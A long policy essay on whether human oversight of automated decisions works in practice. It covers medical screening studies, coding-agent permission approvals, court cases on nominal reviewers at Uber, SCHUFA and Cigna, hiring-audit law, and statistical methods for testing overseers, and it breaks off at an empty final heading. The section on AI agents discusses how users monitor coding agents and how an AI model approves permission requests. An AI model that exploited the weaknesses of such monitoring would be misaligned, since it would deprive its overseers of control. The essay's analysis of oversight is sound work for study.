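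*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extremely high or low ones. When they disagreed with the algorithm, they argued that it put too much weight on historical data and particular risk factors. If the Allegheny workers also ignored mid-range scores, that could explain some of their success with the underestimated calls, even if they never suspected that the scores were wrong. The children would still have been protected, but the tool would have contributed little to those decisions.

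### Mammography in Sweden

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together in practice comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system rated each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk ratings.

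In a screening trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that using AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Finding more cancers does not always help, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. A stricter test is whether fewer cancers appear between screenings, since many of these were missed at screening or grew quickly. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore shows that the new workflow was at least about as safe on this measure, with much less work for radiologists, but not that it was safer.

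The trial tested a whole workflow, in which the AI changed both how many people read each image and what they saw. It does not show what an oversight duty achieves, because it had no group in which AI decided alone to compare with AI supervised by a radiologist. The 80.5% is a share of cancers, not of the AI's errors, so it leaves unclear whether the radiologists often corrected the AI or the AI mostly drew their attention to cancers they would have missed.

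The hospitals used the AI's rating to assign a second reader only to the mammograms that seemed most likely to need one, much like the bank in the earlier calculation that sent only doubtful files to its loan officer. With this workflow, radiologists found more cancers in fewer readings, so the number of people who check each decision is a poor measure of its safety. But a regulator could not assume the same result for loans or benefits, because radiologists examine the image itself and train for years to interpret it, and doctors eventually learn whether most of the women had cancer.

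### Losing the skill to check

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers who had never screened calls without the tool would notice its errors as well as experienced workers did. Even experienced people might lose this ability if they rely on AI for long enough. An overseer without it would still have the authority to override the tool, but would recognise fewer occasions to do so.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for such a loss of skill at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

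The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so a lack of basic training does not explain the fall.

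The result fits the idea that doctors had come to depend on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational and had no comparison centre without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may find fewer growths. The patients examined without AI may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so some of the fall may reflect habits of attention that could recover quickly.

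A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them examine patients unaided. It could also test whether regular sessions without AI prevent the loss of skill. Meanwhile, employers can measure any loss among their own staff by periodically testing overseers without the system, as the EDPS recommends. These tests would reveal a decline like the one in Poland only if the employer had also tested the overseers before introducing the AI.

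Skill loss would also complicate the mammography results. The radiologists in Sweden had learned to read mammograms without AI, and the same workflow might perform less well with radiologists who have always had an AI system to mark suspicious areas.

### AI agents and their users

Many people now oversee AI without a legal duty to do so, because they use AI agents. A coding agent may read files, run commands and change code. Developers often keep a human in the loop by having the agent ask permission before it takes steps that could do damage.

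Anthropic (2026), in *Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. The company was concerned that people stop paying attention when they have to approve so many. It introduced a mode in which another AI model decides on many of the requests instead.

Users thus refuse about 7% of requests, a larger share than the Polish counsellors or Spanish police officers changed. But this figure is even weaker evidence about safety than theirs. Probably far fewer than 7% of an agent's requests are dangerous, and if so, the formula for the highest possible detection rate sets no limit, so users could be catching every dangerous request or none. They may also refuse a harmless step because they would rather solve the problem another way.

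In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

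This could be a sensible use of attention, since a person who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day is unlikely to read every request. It is also risky, because an agent can delete a file or send a message before its user reacts. We can't tell from the interruption rate which effect is larger, because some interruptions prevent harm while others only clarify an instruction. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI agents interact, because their combined behaviour is so hard to interpret.

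They also warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of pull requests per developer did double. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which another developer normally reviews before it is added.

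A reviewer with two hours a day can spend 15 minutes on each of eight changes, but only seven and a half minutes on each of 16, unless the firm gives her more time or finds more reviewers. He et al. found no rise in the share of changes that developers later undid, which is some evidence that quality held up despite the pressure on review.

If the number of changes doubles and the share reverted stays the same, developers revert twice as many changes. At a 2% rate, for example, they would revert 20 of 1,000 changes and 40 of 2,000. The rate also excludes problems that developers repair without undoing the change and problems nobody has noticed, such as a security flaw.

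## Court cases and investigations: oversight that exists mainly on paper

An organisation can gain most of the legal benefits of oversight by appointing a person to review every decision, even if the review changes nothing. Court and investigation files are useful evidence of this because judges and investigators can demand records that researchers seldom see. The files also contain the organisations' defences, some of which are reasonable.

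### Why an organisation might settle for a nominal reviewer

Careful review is expensive. If a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a week and spends 15 minutes on each, review takes 250 hours, enough work for about seven full-time officers. At 15 seconds each, one officer could finish in just over four hours. The bank can easily measure the savings, but wrongful refusals mainly hurt applicants, who may never learn of the mistake. The bank therefore has more reason to check approvals carefully than refusals.

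Outsiders struggle to tell careful review from careless. A regulator can confirm that the loan officer is in place, attended a course and clicked on every file, but cannot see whether she paid attention. Spending on visible procedures therefore protects the lender from criticism more than spending on her time does. The AI Act's softened literacy duty, which requires effort rather than results, has a similar effect.

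Having a named reviewer may also put a decision outside the scope of rules on full automation, such as Article 22 of the GDPR. If something goes wrong, the reviewer may take the blame for a system she barely controls, a role Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

This can happen without bad faith. A manager might set up a proper review, then raise the officer's quota slightly every few months until she can only skim. Legislators may share the responsibility. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, argues that EU law repeatedly inserts humans into automated processes without settling why they are needed or what standard they should meet. An organisation that doesn't know why it needs a reviewer will struggle to judge whether she is doing her job.

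### Uber drivers' accounts

Four Uber drivers lost their accounts, and with them their income from the company, after Uber accused them of fraud. They argued in the Dutch courts that software had made the decision. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber replied that the software only raised the initial suspicion. Uber said two members of its risk team then had to examine other facts and confirm or rule out the fraud.

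In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation. The law firm De Clercq reports that both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, and that the court regarded this as "meaningful human intervention". In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court quotes the judgment as finding that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

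The courts differed mainly in how much proof they wanted. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber said its team in Kraków investigated every case by hand. But the appeal judges had seen no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding what to do. Nor had Uber given the three drivers a chance to respond. The fourth driver had attended an interview before Uber closed his account, and the court considered it plausible that a person had really been involved.

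The judges ruled on the evidence and did not watch the team at work. An employee might have studied a driver's trips closely without ever speaking to him. An interview is also an imperfect sign of good review, because a company could listen to every driver and still follow the software. However, Uber was best placed to show what its reviewers did, and accepting a written procedure as proof would make it very easy for companies to do the minimum.

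The ruling also gave companies another reason to involve a person. The drivers had asked how the algorithms worked, but the court held that the right to an explanation covered only fully automated decisions. The driver who got an interview therefore had a weaker claim to an explanation than the three who did not. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the legal researcher Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He notes that Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. The final AI Act partly fills the gap with a right to an explanation of decisions that deployers base on the output of many high-risk systems.

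Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber adamant 'meaningful human review' exists*. The EU agency Eurofound records that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the appeal ruling.

In a separate case in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL, the French authority, which cooperated in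 the investigation, refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber has appealed. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions and the other four years.

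The fine is about 1,400 times the 2023 penalties, but it shows less about nominal reviewers than the appeal court case does. The authority complained that nobody reviewed these decisions, whereas the appeal court had to judge whether a review that Uber described in some detail was more than nominal.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

In Germany, banks, landlords and phone companies often consult SCHUFA, a private agency that scores how likely people are to make their payments. After a lender refused her credit, a woman asked SCHUFA in 2018 to explain her poor score. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the rest as a trade secret. She complained to the data protection authority and then went to court in Wiesbaden, where the court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

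On a narrow reading of Article 22, SCHUFA had only calculated a score, and the lender had decided to refuse the loan. The lender could say that an employee made the decision, though the employee might only have read the score and might not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The applicant would then have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, the company that understood the score.

The Court rejected this reading in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It was also concerned that the narrow reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had argued earlier that year that such a score largely predetermines the lender's choice and makes the lender's own step a formality, according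 to Biber. The Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to determine, among other things, whether German law validly authorised such scoring.

SCHUFA said after the judgment that most of its customers consider its scores important but not decisive on their own. A bank that uses the scores this way may fall outside the ruling. The Court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A bank that refuses every applicant below a certain score clearly meets the test, but a bank that refuses 80% of those applicants after looking at their income and debts is harder to classify. Its officers might be deferring to the score, or most of these applicants might also have low incomes and large debts.

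The ruling is still awkward for organisations that rely on a nominal reviewer, because it focuses on how far the score determines the outcome. Adding an employee at the end of the process makes no difference if she reliably follows the score.

### Cigna's doctors

The American health insurer Cigna promised in its plans that a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. It also used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to find claims in which the procedure did not match a diagnosis that Cigna accepted for it. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors were rejecting these claims without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim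 denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025).

At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 75 full-time doctors over the same two months. The average does not show how the doctors divided their time. They might have looked at a few claims properly and signed off the rest in batches, but they cannot have read most of the files.

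Patients sued in California. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors controlled PxDx. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected this interpretation, which would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that it conflicted with the plan's plain language, and he allowed the patients to proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members.

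The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he considered whether the patients' allegations would support a claim if true, and did not decide whether they were true. Cigna also won several points. Three plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed that it had denied their claims in other ways. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) adds that all the plaintiffs had failed to state a proper claim for the denied benefits themselves, though the judge let them try again.

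The case was still far from a verdict in August 2026. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the patients have until 29 October 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a wider group, and that Cigna reply in January 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

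Cigna calls ProPublica's report misleading. It says PxDx is a simple sorting process that uses no AI or algorithm, and that insurers and public health programmes have long used similar ones. It also says that nobody goes without care, because the review takes place after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna denies the claim. These points bear on how much harm the denials did, but they do not answer the complaint that Cigna promised a doctor's judgment and had doctors only sign the denials. Cigna could reasonably argue that nobody needs a doctor to spot that a test never suits a certain diagnosis, but then its plans should not have promised a doctor's review.

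### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify candidates. The law does not require human reviewers, but human involvement helps determine which tools it covers.

Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgment. Suppose a recruiter receives a score for each applicant and also reads their CVs. The employer needs an audit if she always follows the score in practice, but not if she gives the score and the CV equal weight. The employer decides for itself which case applies, and outsiders cannot easily check.

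In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, a situation they call "null compliance". An employer without an audit might have ignored the duty, used no such tool, or decided that its recruiters had enough influence to put the tool outside the law's scope.

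Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected members of each group more than 80% as often as members of the most successful group. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough threshold for discrimination. The tools might have been fair, but employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

Enforcement did not make up for this. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, covers the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints, but rejected applicants have little chance of knowing that an employer used a tool, let alone how much weight the recruiter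 gave it.

### The Uber test car

Overseers can also fail when they have real power to intervene. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. A safety driver was at the wheel and could take control at any time. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to react.

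In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. She would probably have had time to avoid it if she had been attentive, unlike an overseer who could not have prevented the harm.

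But the investigators also faulted Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber kept the manufacturer's emergency braking off while its own system was driving. Some months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It rarely checked the recordings of its drivers, and it had done too little to keep them from losing attention, as people are well known to do when automation usually works.

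Uber had forbidden its drivers to use their phones, so on paper an alert person supervised every car. After the crash, Uber stopped its tests, and when it resumed them it again put two people in each car. In 2019, prosecutors concluded that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the driver with negligent homicide the next year. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' probation.

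The criminal case dealt with one person's conduct on one night, so a company that learned only from its outcome might hire more careful drivers. The investigators' findings were also reasons to change the software, the staffing and the supervision of drivers.

### What regulators count as meaningful involvement

Joint guidance from EU data protection authorities in 2018, quoted in the Spanish authority AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, states that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

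"Actual influence" is harder to apply than it looks. A reviewer may study each file closely and still agree with a very accurate system every time. Her review is genuine even though it changes no decisions.

The Spanish authority also suggests checking whether the reviewer has been given the power to change the outcome, understands the system and the subject, can disagree without pressure or penalty, and has the necessary information, tools and time. Its example is a reviewer who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which works out at 21 pages a minute. The same calculation would have exposed the problem at Cigna without anyone needing to know what the doctors were thinking.

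The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on a more detailed tool in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It has questions for organisations under four headings: the human, technology and design, process, and governance. One question is whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. That instruction undermines the reviewers' judgment even if they have time and training.

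The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens stresses that its questions are not a checklist. It also warns that focusing on the reviewer can distract from a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical no matter how well someone checks it. Green makes a similar objection to oversight duties in general.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which set the British test of "meaningful human involvement", lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't qualify. It also relaxed the restrictions on full automation. Companies may now automate most significant decisions that don't involve especially sensitive data, such as health records, if they inform people and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A British lender therefore has less need to pretend that a person decided, but it still has some reason to, because these safeguards apply only to solely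 automated decisions.

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision on that basis. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially assisted a human, but the regulator dropped it after businesses criticized that provision.

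| Rule | Involvement that takes a decision or tool outside the rule | What the organisation then avoids |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 of the GDPR | A competent reviewer with authority considers all relevant data and can influence the result | The restrictions on solely automated decisions |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act | "Meaningful" involvement, judged partly by how far the decision rests on profiling | Duties to inform people and let them contest the decision under these rules |
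| California, automated decision rules | A person can interpret the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | Duties to give notice, explain the decision and, in many cases, offer an opt-out |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The tool's output neither outweighs every other criterion nor overrules other conclusions | A yearly bias audit and notices to candidates |

All four rules require less of an organisation that involves a person in its decisions, so each must define that involvement strictly enough to exclude a nominal reviewer. California's definition comes closest to describing what the reviewer must do with a case, but a company could still claim that someone who spent a few seconds on an output had "analysed" it.

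The AI Act largely avoids this incentive, because the loan officer's presence doesn't exempt the bank's system from the high-risk rules. The Act does exempt some systems that do not materially influence decisions, and providers assess for themselves whether their products qualify. As adopted in 2024, it does not allow this exemption for systems that profile people, which rules it out for credit scoring.

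### How common minimal compliance is

These cases prove that oversight can be largely nominal in organisations with money and lawyers, but not how often this happens. If 1,000 organisations used AI to make decisions about people and five were exposed for having nominal reviewers, the true number could be 50, with one in ten exposed, or 500, with one in a hundred exposed.

The cases that reach a court or the press are also unusual. The Uber drivers had the support of a union and a digital rights group, and ProPublica had internal documents from Cigna. A benefit claimant who receives an unexplained refusal usually has no such support or documents, so similar failures in welfare offices may stay hidden. On the other hand, a bank whose loan officers do their job well gives no one a reason to investigate it, so lawsuits are poor evidence of how common such banks are.

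Legal findings partly reflect how well an organisation keeps records. A company with conscientious reviewers and poor documentation could lose a case like Uber's, while one that carefully documents a worthless review might win. Several of the findings are also provisional, because Uber is appealing its fine and no court has yet decided what Cigna's doctors did.

The very low override rates in Polish job centres suggest that weak review can be routine across a whole public service, but they do not show whether anyone intended it. Wright and colleagues' survey comes closer to measuring how common avoidance is, because it started from a list of employers rather than from complaints. It still cannot be used to calculate a rate of non-compliance, because nobody knows how many of its 391 employers used a tool that the law covered.

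## How a regulator could test whether oversight works

A regulator can inspect an organisation's documents about its oversight, or it can measure how well the overseers perform. Inspecting documents is easier, but an organisation can produce them without improving any decisions. Measuring performance can show how many of the system's errors overseers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change.

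### From checklists to experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect testing under the AI Act to fall between these two approaches. The approach that takes less work is a checklist based on Article 14. An auditor might ask whether the overseer has been told about her tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button.

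A bank could probably complete such a list in a few days from records it already keeps. The completed list would show that the training and the button exist, which has some value. Documenting oversight can also expose a bad design. When Gaube and colleagues tested a documentation template on a hiring system, they noticed that its two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. But a bank can complete the automation bias item by emailing its loan officers a single slide, and a provider can do so by adding a warning to the manual.

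The most expensive option is an experiment in which real overseers work with the system while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, correct them and stop the system when they should. If reviewing a loan file takes 15 minutes, a test with 100 files takes one officer 25 hours. The bank also needs people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction to design the study and interpret the results, and it may have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

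An experiment shows only how certain people performed on certain cases, so an organisation can influence the result by choosing both. A provider might test its product on experts and then sell it to banks that employ novices. A bank might pick its best officers, warn them in advance and halve their workload for the week. It might also repeat the test and report only the best result. Suppose officers must catch at least 40 of 50 errors to pass, and the bank's officers catch 70% on average. They have about an 8% chance of passing one test, but about a one in three chance of passing at least one of five. A regulator could prevent much of this by drawing overseers at random from the staff rota, keeping their workload normal and making the bank register each test before it starts.

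Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. However, a bank with excellent paperwork and reviewers in name only would get clear results on the checklist and avoid the experiment, so a regulator should also test some organisations at random.

### Where the technical standards stand

Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, organisations could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. The EU is relying on harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to conform with the law, as SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. If a standard asked only for documents, a provider would therefore need only documents to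 claim this presumption.

The standard for human oversight is still at an early stage. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) listed oversight in the same draft as logging and transparency. Oversight now has its own draft, EN 18229-3, which was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

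The draft seems to call for some evidence of performance. Its table of contents, published by DIN, Germany's standards body, lists a clause called "Testing for automation bias" and sections on reaction times, overload and documentation. But the testing clause shares a page with the one on awareness of automation bias and the start of another section, which leaves little room for a detailed test. The table of contents does not show who would take the test or whether there is a pass mark, and the full draft costs at least €105.20.

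The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It also has a section on measures for deployers to carry out. A provider could still plausibly run the test before selling the system, with people who have never worked at the bank.

The international document ISO/IEC 42105 covers human oversight in all types of organisation. ETUC reports that the ballot on its draft ran until 19 February 2026. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), its scope is to provide "guidance", so an organisation could presumably follow it without proving that its overseers catch errors.

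The European draft standard on oversight would be ready around March 2027, nine months before Article 14 starts to apply, if it moved at the same pace as the AI Act standard on quality management. A draft of that standard failed its first vote in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments. The standards bodies adopted the final version on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

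### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as only a duty to notify people. A warning alone may achieve little, as in the spacecraft experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this minimal reading because Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and that requirement makes no sense if nobody checks whether the awareness measures work.

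Research traces automation bias to interface design, tiredness, workload, training and the social environment. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, and the bank controls most of the rest, but the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the bank's duty, as deployer, to choose competent overseers plausibly obliges it to make them aware of the bias too. Even that duty would not cover measures such as a smaller caseload, which could reduce an officer's bias without making her more aware of it.

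The uneven split could even encourage bad design. To show that it takes automation bias seriously, a provider might have its system display warnings that its outputs may be wrong, so that overseers reject more of them. The harm from wrong overrides would then fall on the bank and its applicants.

Enforcement is also difficult because one bad decision cannot prove automation bias, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions and records.

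Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. In an example from Langer and colleagues, a provider promises that its hiring system will select every group at least 80% as often as the most successful group. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so women's selection rate is 75% of men's. An overseer could call this unfair or point out that selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A tester could not mark either answer as clearly wrong.

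Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with the causes of all relevant biases and their remedies. The "gold standard" could be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would accept the cost. A cheaper version would be a checklist that psychologists have verified.

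One objection is that the research is unsettled. Studies disagree, for example, about whether explanations help overseers, so a provider could cite whichever result suits its product. A duty that changes with the research would also be hard for a small company to follow. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge the uncertainty and expect courts to give more weight to research from institutions independent of industry.

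They also concede that industry interests may capture the standards process. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency about how the AI standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She was responding to a complaint that asked for experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and committee minutes to be published. A reference to research might change very little if the companies that sell AI systems could decide which research counts.

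### What could serve as evidence

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results than either the person or the AI alone. A regulator has to decide which goal it is testing. A simulated system failure, for example, would show whether loan officers can assess files without the AI, but not whether they notice a wrong recommendation.

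The May 2026 checklist from the EDPS includes several measurements that a regulator could ask for.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How an organisation could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The detection rate for the kinds of error in the test | Plant obvious errors |
| Logged overrides | How often overseers intervene, and in which cases | Encourage overrides that make no difference |
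| Time per case | Reviews too short to be genuine | Tell staff to leave files open |
| Sampled decisions | Errors that got past the overseer | Show the checker the original decision |
| Disagreement between reviewers | Cases that one reviewer missed or misjudged | Let the reviewers confer |

Time is the easiest of these to measure. A two-second review is almost certainly worthless, but an officer may have spent much of a ten-minute review away from her desk. Averages can also mislead. If an officer spends ten seconds on each of 90 files and eight and a half minutes on each of another ten, her average is one minute per file.

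The checklist recommends recording and analysing every override. Since the override rate alone is a poor measure of accuracy, an auditor should re-decide a sample of overridden cases to see how many overrides were right. A regulator should not reward a high override rate, because the EDPS regards a system that needs frequent intervention as unfit for use.

Checking a sample of all decisions can reveal errors the overseer missed. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sample size, and wants the sample to include different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 decisions a week and eight errors get past its officers. A random sample of 100 decisions has about a 43% chance of containing none of these errors, so the bank would have to combine the results of many weeks. The person who checks the sample should decide each case before seeing the AI's recommendation, or she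 may repeat the officer's mistake.

The checklist also includes documenting how often operators agree. High agreement is weak evidence of good oversight, because two officers who each reject 5% of recommendations at random will agree in about 90% of cases, since both accept nearly everything. The overlap between the errors they find is more informative. Suppose two officers review the same files separately, and an auditor confirms that the first found 30 errors and the second 25, with 15 in common. The first officer found 15 of the second's 25, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. The second found 15 of the first's 30, which suggests 50%. These estimates are too high if both officers tend to miss the same difficult errors.

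### Planting errors

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure the detection rate, because the tester knows where the errors are. The EDPS recommends such tests only where they do not harm operators' performance or affect individuals, so if an officer missed a planted refusal, the bank would have to intercept it before it reached the applicant. The planted errors should resemble the system's real errors, including subtle ones, since overseers who catch one kind may miss another.

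Suppose an overseer catches 40 of 50 planted errors. Her measured detection rate is 80%, but she might have done better or worse with another 50. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is roughly 67% to 89%, so a regulator that required a detection rate of at least 70% could not be confident that she met it.

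| Errors caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

The test must also include correct outputs, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. Suppose the overseer catches 80% of errors but also rejects 4% of correct outputs, and the system is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 cases. She corrects 16 errors but creates about 39, so the total rises from 20 to about 43. At these rates, her review reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 4.8% of cases.

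The test needs a large number of correct outputs. If she rejects 2 of 50, the 95% interval for her false override rate runs from about 1% to 13%, so she could be either an excellent overseer or a harmful one. If she rejects 18 of 450, the interval narrows to 2.5% to 6.2%. The bank could save time by using its officers' ordinary decisions for this part of the test, provided someone independently checks which of the rejected outputs were correct.

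A test in which one file in ten contains an error may overstate how vigilant the overseer is at work, where perhaps one file in 100 does. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at staying alert during long periods of passive monitoring. An overseer who rarely sees an error may also become less suspicious. In the textbook signal detection model, an overseer who catches 80% of errors while rejecting 4% of correct outputs would catch only about 60% if she became trusting enough to reject just 1% of correct outputs, even if she could still tell correct outputs from errors equally well.

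The bank could make the test more realistic by planting an error in only one of every 100 files. It would then need 5,000 files to plant 50 errors. At 15 minutes per file, reviewing them would take one officer about 180 working days or a team of 20 about nine, though the team's result would not show how well any one officer performed. If the system's own error rate was 1%, even this would double the number of errors the officers saw, which might make them more vigilant than usual and distort the test. If the bank planted errors permanently, any extra vigilance would also be a benefit.

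### Publishing the results

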